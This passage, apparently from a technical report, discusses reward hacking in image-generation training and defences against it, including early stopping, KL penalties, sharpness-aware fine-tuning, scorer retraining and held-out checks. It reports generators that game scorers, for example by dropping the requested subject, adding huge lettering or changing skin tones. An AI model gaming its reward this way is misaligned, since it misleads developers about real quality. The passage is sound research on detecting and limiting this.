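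Adding ArtifactReward to HPS changed GPT-4o's grades on the WISE test as follows.

| Generator and reward | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro-1B, untrained | 0.2420 | 0.3550 | 0.3790 |
| Janus-Pro-1B, HPS | 0.2960 | 0.4515 | 0.6115 |
| Janus-Pro-1B, HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.3000 | 0.5760 | 0.5470 |
| Janus-Pro-7B, untrained | 0.4340 | 0.5470 | 0.5528 |
| Janus-Pro-7B, HPS | 0.4160 | 0.4745 | 0.6530 |
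| Janus-Pro-7B, HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.4255 | 0.6605 | 0.5815 |

For the small generator, realism rose from 0.4515 to 0.5760 and the aesthetic grade fell from 0.6115 to 0.5470. Hong and colleagues attribute the drop to less exaggerated colour, which many users would welcome. The larger generator is a harder test because training with HPS alone had made it less realistic. With ArtifactReward, its realism rose above its untrained level, but its consistency stayed slightly below. ArtifactReward misjudges about a fifth of the pairs, and longer training could favour the kinds of defect it misses.

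### Stopping early or staying close to the start

The simplest way to limit a search is to stop it early. In Ba and colleagues' run on CLIP similarity, stopping at step 200 instead of step 400 would have kept the losses on both preference scorers below 0.1%, but it would also have given up just over half of the gain in CLIP similarity. A developer can only identify step 200 as the stopping point by measuring something other than CLIP similarity during the run.

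Ba and colleagues object that early stopping leaves the cause of hacking in place. They blame pushing every prompt towards the same maximum score, when some prompts allow much higher scores than others. That diagnosis is doubtful, because the loss they criticise is a constant minus the scores, and changing the constant doesn't change the gradient. Their remedy may still help. Before training, the generator makes a batch of pictures for each prompt, and the program keeps those that no other picture outscores on every scorer. Training then moves weaker pictures towards the scores of the kept pictures, which act as a separate cap for each prompt. People preferred the results in nearly 80% of comparisons.

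A KL penalty lets training continue, but its best strength depends on the task. Wang and colleagues varied it in GDRO, their method for training on groups of pictures that the generator made before training. When the reward was legible text, a strength of 6 raised the text score to about 0.85 within roughly 100 steps, but quality soon collapsed. A strength of 12 worked better. When the reward was GenEval, 6 worked better than 12, and 4 led to collapse. Wang and colleagues suggest that fixing the number and position of objects takes larger changes to a picture than fixing its text. A setting copied from another project may therefore be too weak to prevent hacking or too strong to allow improvement.

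A KL penalty can also limit a search that leaves the generator's weights alone. Direct Noise Optimization (DNO) adjusts the random noise behind a single picture to raise its score. When the request was for a fly and the score was the aesthetic rating, DNO produced a high-scoring picture with no fly in it. DNO already keeps the noise close to ordinary noise, but a tiny change in the noise can produce a very different picture. Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *MIRA*, therefore penalise changes in the pictures that the noise leads to:

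$$\mathcal{L}(z)=-r(x_0,c)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl[p(x_0|z,c)\,\|\,p(x_0|z_0,c)\bigr]$$

Here $z_0$ is the original noise, $z$ the adjusted noise, $c$ the prompt and $x_0$ the finished picture. Calculating this KL divergence exactly isn't feasible, so MIRA estimates it from the generator's own predictions at each denoising step. It is still unknown how closely the estimate follows the true value.

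MIRA gives up most of the reward gain. On 45 animal prompts, DNO raised the average aesthetic rating from 5.37 to 9.04, while MIRA raised it to 5.65, less than a tenth as much. Choosing the best of 50 ordinary pictures reached 6.11 in a third of the time. However, MIRA's pictures still showed the right animals, and 100 volunteers preferred them to DNO's in 80.3% of comparisons.

That win rate partly reflects how bad DNO's pictures were. GPT-4o picked DNO's picture over the unoptimised one for only 42% of the prompts, so the unoptimised pictures also beat DNO's. It picked MIRA's picture over the unoptimised one for 60% of the prompts, but that is only 27 out of 45 and could easily be luck. A more demanding test would be to stop DNO when it reached a rating of 5.65 and compare those pictures with MIRA's.

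### Avoiding narrow peaks in the score

Many exploits depend on finely tuned pixels, so a small change to the picture destroys their high score. Kim and Sim, in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, a paper from the CVPR 2026 conference, use this to separate exploits from real improvements. Their method trains on roughly the lowest score in a small neighbourhood of the picture:

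$$\min_{\|\epsilon\|<\rho} r(x+\epsilon)\approx r\!\left(x-\rho\,\frac{\nabla r(x)}{\|\nabla r(x)\|}\right)$$

The program takes one small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest, then trains the generator to score well after that step. Suppose one picture drops from 0.90 to 0.30 after the step, while another drops only from 0.70 to 0.65. Ordinary training favours the first picture, but this method favours the second because it scores higher after the step. The method also makes a similar worst-case change to the generator's weights. AugCLIP uses the same principle, but averages over random alterations instead of looking for the worst one.

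Unlike the other limits, this one didn't lower the reported reward. Kim and Sim trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with several gradient methods. On one set of prompts, adding their method to ReFL raised the HPS score from 34.95 to 35.81, PickScore from 21.96 to 22.13, and ImageReward from 0.794 to 0.903. Adding it to AlignProp raised HPS from 24.93 to 32.02, but AlignProp alone had barely improved on the untrained generator's 23.57, so much of that gain may come from fixing a run that was going badly. Seventeen people compared pictures from two larger generators and preferred those made with the new method in 57% to 68% of cases, depending on the generator, the training method and the question.

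The method requires extra gradient calculations at every training step. It also can't remove exploits that still score highly when every pixel changes a little, such as a written word, an added person or a slightly oversaturated sky.

### Retraining the scorer

A developer who finds an exploit can add examples of it to the scorer's training data. Bukharin and colleagues use a second language model to find such examples in text automatically. Targeted examples can work well against the flaw they represent, as they did for Master-RM, the judge that learned to reject truncated answers.

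This kind of adversarial training requires the developer to tell which high-scoring answers are poor, which is easy for gibberish but hard for a persuasive answer with a subtle mistake. Without people to check, the developer needs another scorer, which has its own errors. The retrained scorer is also frozen once a model starts training against it, and a different search may find flaws that the adversary missed.

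Retraining the scorer on new human ratings deals with outputs that have drifted away from its training data. For example, a scorer trained on answers of 50 to 150 words might learn that longer is better, when the best length is 200. Once optimised answers reach about 300 words, people can rate a sample of answers between 250 and 350 words long. A straight line fitted to those ratings slopes downwards, so optimisation starts to shorten the answers. A scorer trained only on the new ratings would keep rewarding shorter answers even below 200 words, so it needs the old ratings as well, and enough flexibility to learn a curve.

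Refreshing the scorer requires new human labels at every round. It also changes the meaning of the score, since 0.8 from the new scorer may not be equivalent to 0.8 from the old one, so the developer needs a fixed held-out measure to follow progress across rounds. Ba and colleagues took the less demanding approach of removing a scorer when it fails. They give a vision-language model a description of the early signs of collapse, and it inspects the pictures during training. If it sees those signs, the program drops the responsible scorer and resumes from an earlier saved version of the generator. Going back to an earlier version is often the only option, because a developer can't delete an exploit from a generator's weights by hand, as they could from a system prompt.

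### Whether a frozen scorer must eventually fail

Every frozen scorer arguably fails under enough search. Its errors never change, so an exploit that works once works every time. An unlimited search would find the highest-scoring output, which is good only if no error raises a bad output's score above that of every good output. There are vastly more meaningless images and strings than meaningful ones, so large errors have many places to occur. The meaningless image that fits ten painting titles and Zhang and colleagues' gibberish both support this.

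The usual reply is that real searches are limited. Suppose the starting generator produces a particular exploit once in a trillion pictures. A search that picks the best of 1,000 samples then has a one-in-a-billion chance of encountering it, and a developer can ignore the risk.

However, the protection a limit gives depends on the kind of search. Best-of-1,000 has a KL divergence of about 5.9 from the starting generator. At the same divergence, a trained generator could produce the exploit in about 23% of its pictures, although the starting generator produces it only once in a trillion. Reinforcement learning is very unlikely to find an exploit that rare, because it has to sample the exploit by chance before it can reinforce it. But a search that uses the scorer's gradient can move towards an exploit without having sampled it.

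Limiting the search also does little against errors that are common in ordinary outputs. Wang and colleagues' raters already liked the pictures with huge lettering less after 160 steps, and HPS gives higher scores to strong colours from the first step. The argument that a scorer will eventually fail is convincing, but it provides little evidence about a modest search, such as choosing among 100 pictures. Limiting the search is a convincing reply only for rare exploits. A developer who wants to search harder needs evidence that the scorer stays reliable at that level.

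### Detecting hacking during training

The most useful held-out measure comes from a different model family than the reward. HPSv2, PickScore and the aesthetic rating are all built on CLIP, so an error in CLIP can raise their scores too. The same error is less likely to affect ImageReward, UnifiedReward or Grounding DINO.

A second score is a better check for hacks of CLIP if it is unrelated to CLIP, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a real improvement raises any second score 90% of the time, while a hack of CLIP raises a second CLIP-based score 80% of the time and an unrelated score 30% of the time. If a hack and a real improvement were equally likely beforehand, a rise in the CLIP-based score makes a real improvement only 53% likely, while a rise in the unrelated score makes it 75% likely. A fall in the CLIP-based score is more informative than a rise, since it makes a hack 67% likely.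 So the falling HPS score in Ba and colleagues' run on CLIP similarity was a meaningful warning, even though HPS is itself CLIP-based.

Scorers with different encoders can still make the same errors. HPS and ImageReward share no encoder, yet using either as the reward turned most of the Black subjects in one experiment into White ones. Kim and Sim note that other scorers can sensibly stand in for human preference only when their weaknesses are complementary. The rise in ImageReward in their tables is therefore better evidence than the rise in PickScore. Comparing CLIP similarity before and after converting an image to greyscale is an easy additional check for pixel manipulation.

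Averages can also hide damage to individual pictures. Ba and colleagues count the share of pictures that improve on every scorer. With their own method, which aims to improve several scores together, that share was 48% for two scorers and 17% for four.

People should look at pictures from several points in training, because checking only at the end can't show when the damage began. Using the same prompts and starting noise each time, as Wang and colleagues did when comparing methods, makes changes easier to see. Raters should judge the match to the prompt and the picture quality separately, because reinforcement learning with TextNorm improved one and harmed the other. If raters at first choose the trained generator's picture half the time, about 200 independent comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 40%.

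Between human checks, Wang and colleagues use a corrected score that combines the reward $r$ with UnifiedReward's grades. For the text task it is

$$r_{\text{corrected}}=r\,(\hat u-3)+0.2$$

where $\hat u$ is the average of the grades for alignment, coherence and style, each from 1 to 5. For GenEval they leave out alignment, because that grade rose as the pictures lost their detail.

| Generator | Text score | Corrected score | Human votes for best quality |
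|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained FLUX.1-dev | 0.584 | 0.449 | 33.1% |
| GDRO | 0.872 | 0.570 | 33.8% |
| Flow-GRPO, 160 steps | 0.871 | 0.548 | 17.9% |
| Flow-GRPO, 400 steps | 0.954 | 0.481 | 8.1% |

The corrected score falls between steps 160 and 400 of Flow-GRPO while the text score rises, so it correctly shows that the later training did harm. But it ranks both Flow-GRPO versions above the untrained generator, even though people clearly preferred the untrained generator's pictures for quality and for matching the prompt. Multiplying by the reward gives credit for better text even when everything else has got worse.

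The result also depends heavily on subtracting 3. UnifiedReward's average grade fell only from 3.40 to 3.29 between the two Flow-GRPO versions, but subtracting 3 leaves 0.40 and 0.29, a much larger relative drop. If the formula subtracted 2 instead, the step 400 version would score higher than the step 160 version. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the corrected score can show the trend of hacking but can't measure it precisely. The score also loses some of its independence once a developer uses it to choose which version of the generator to keep, because the choice then also favours versions that benefit from UnifiedReward's errors.
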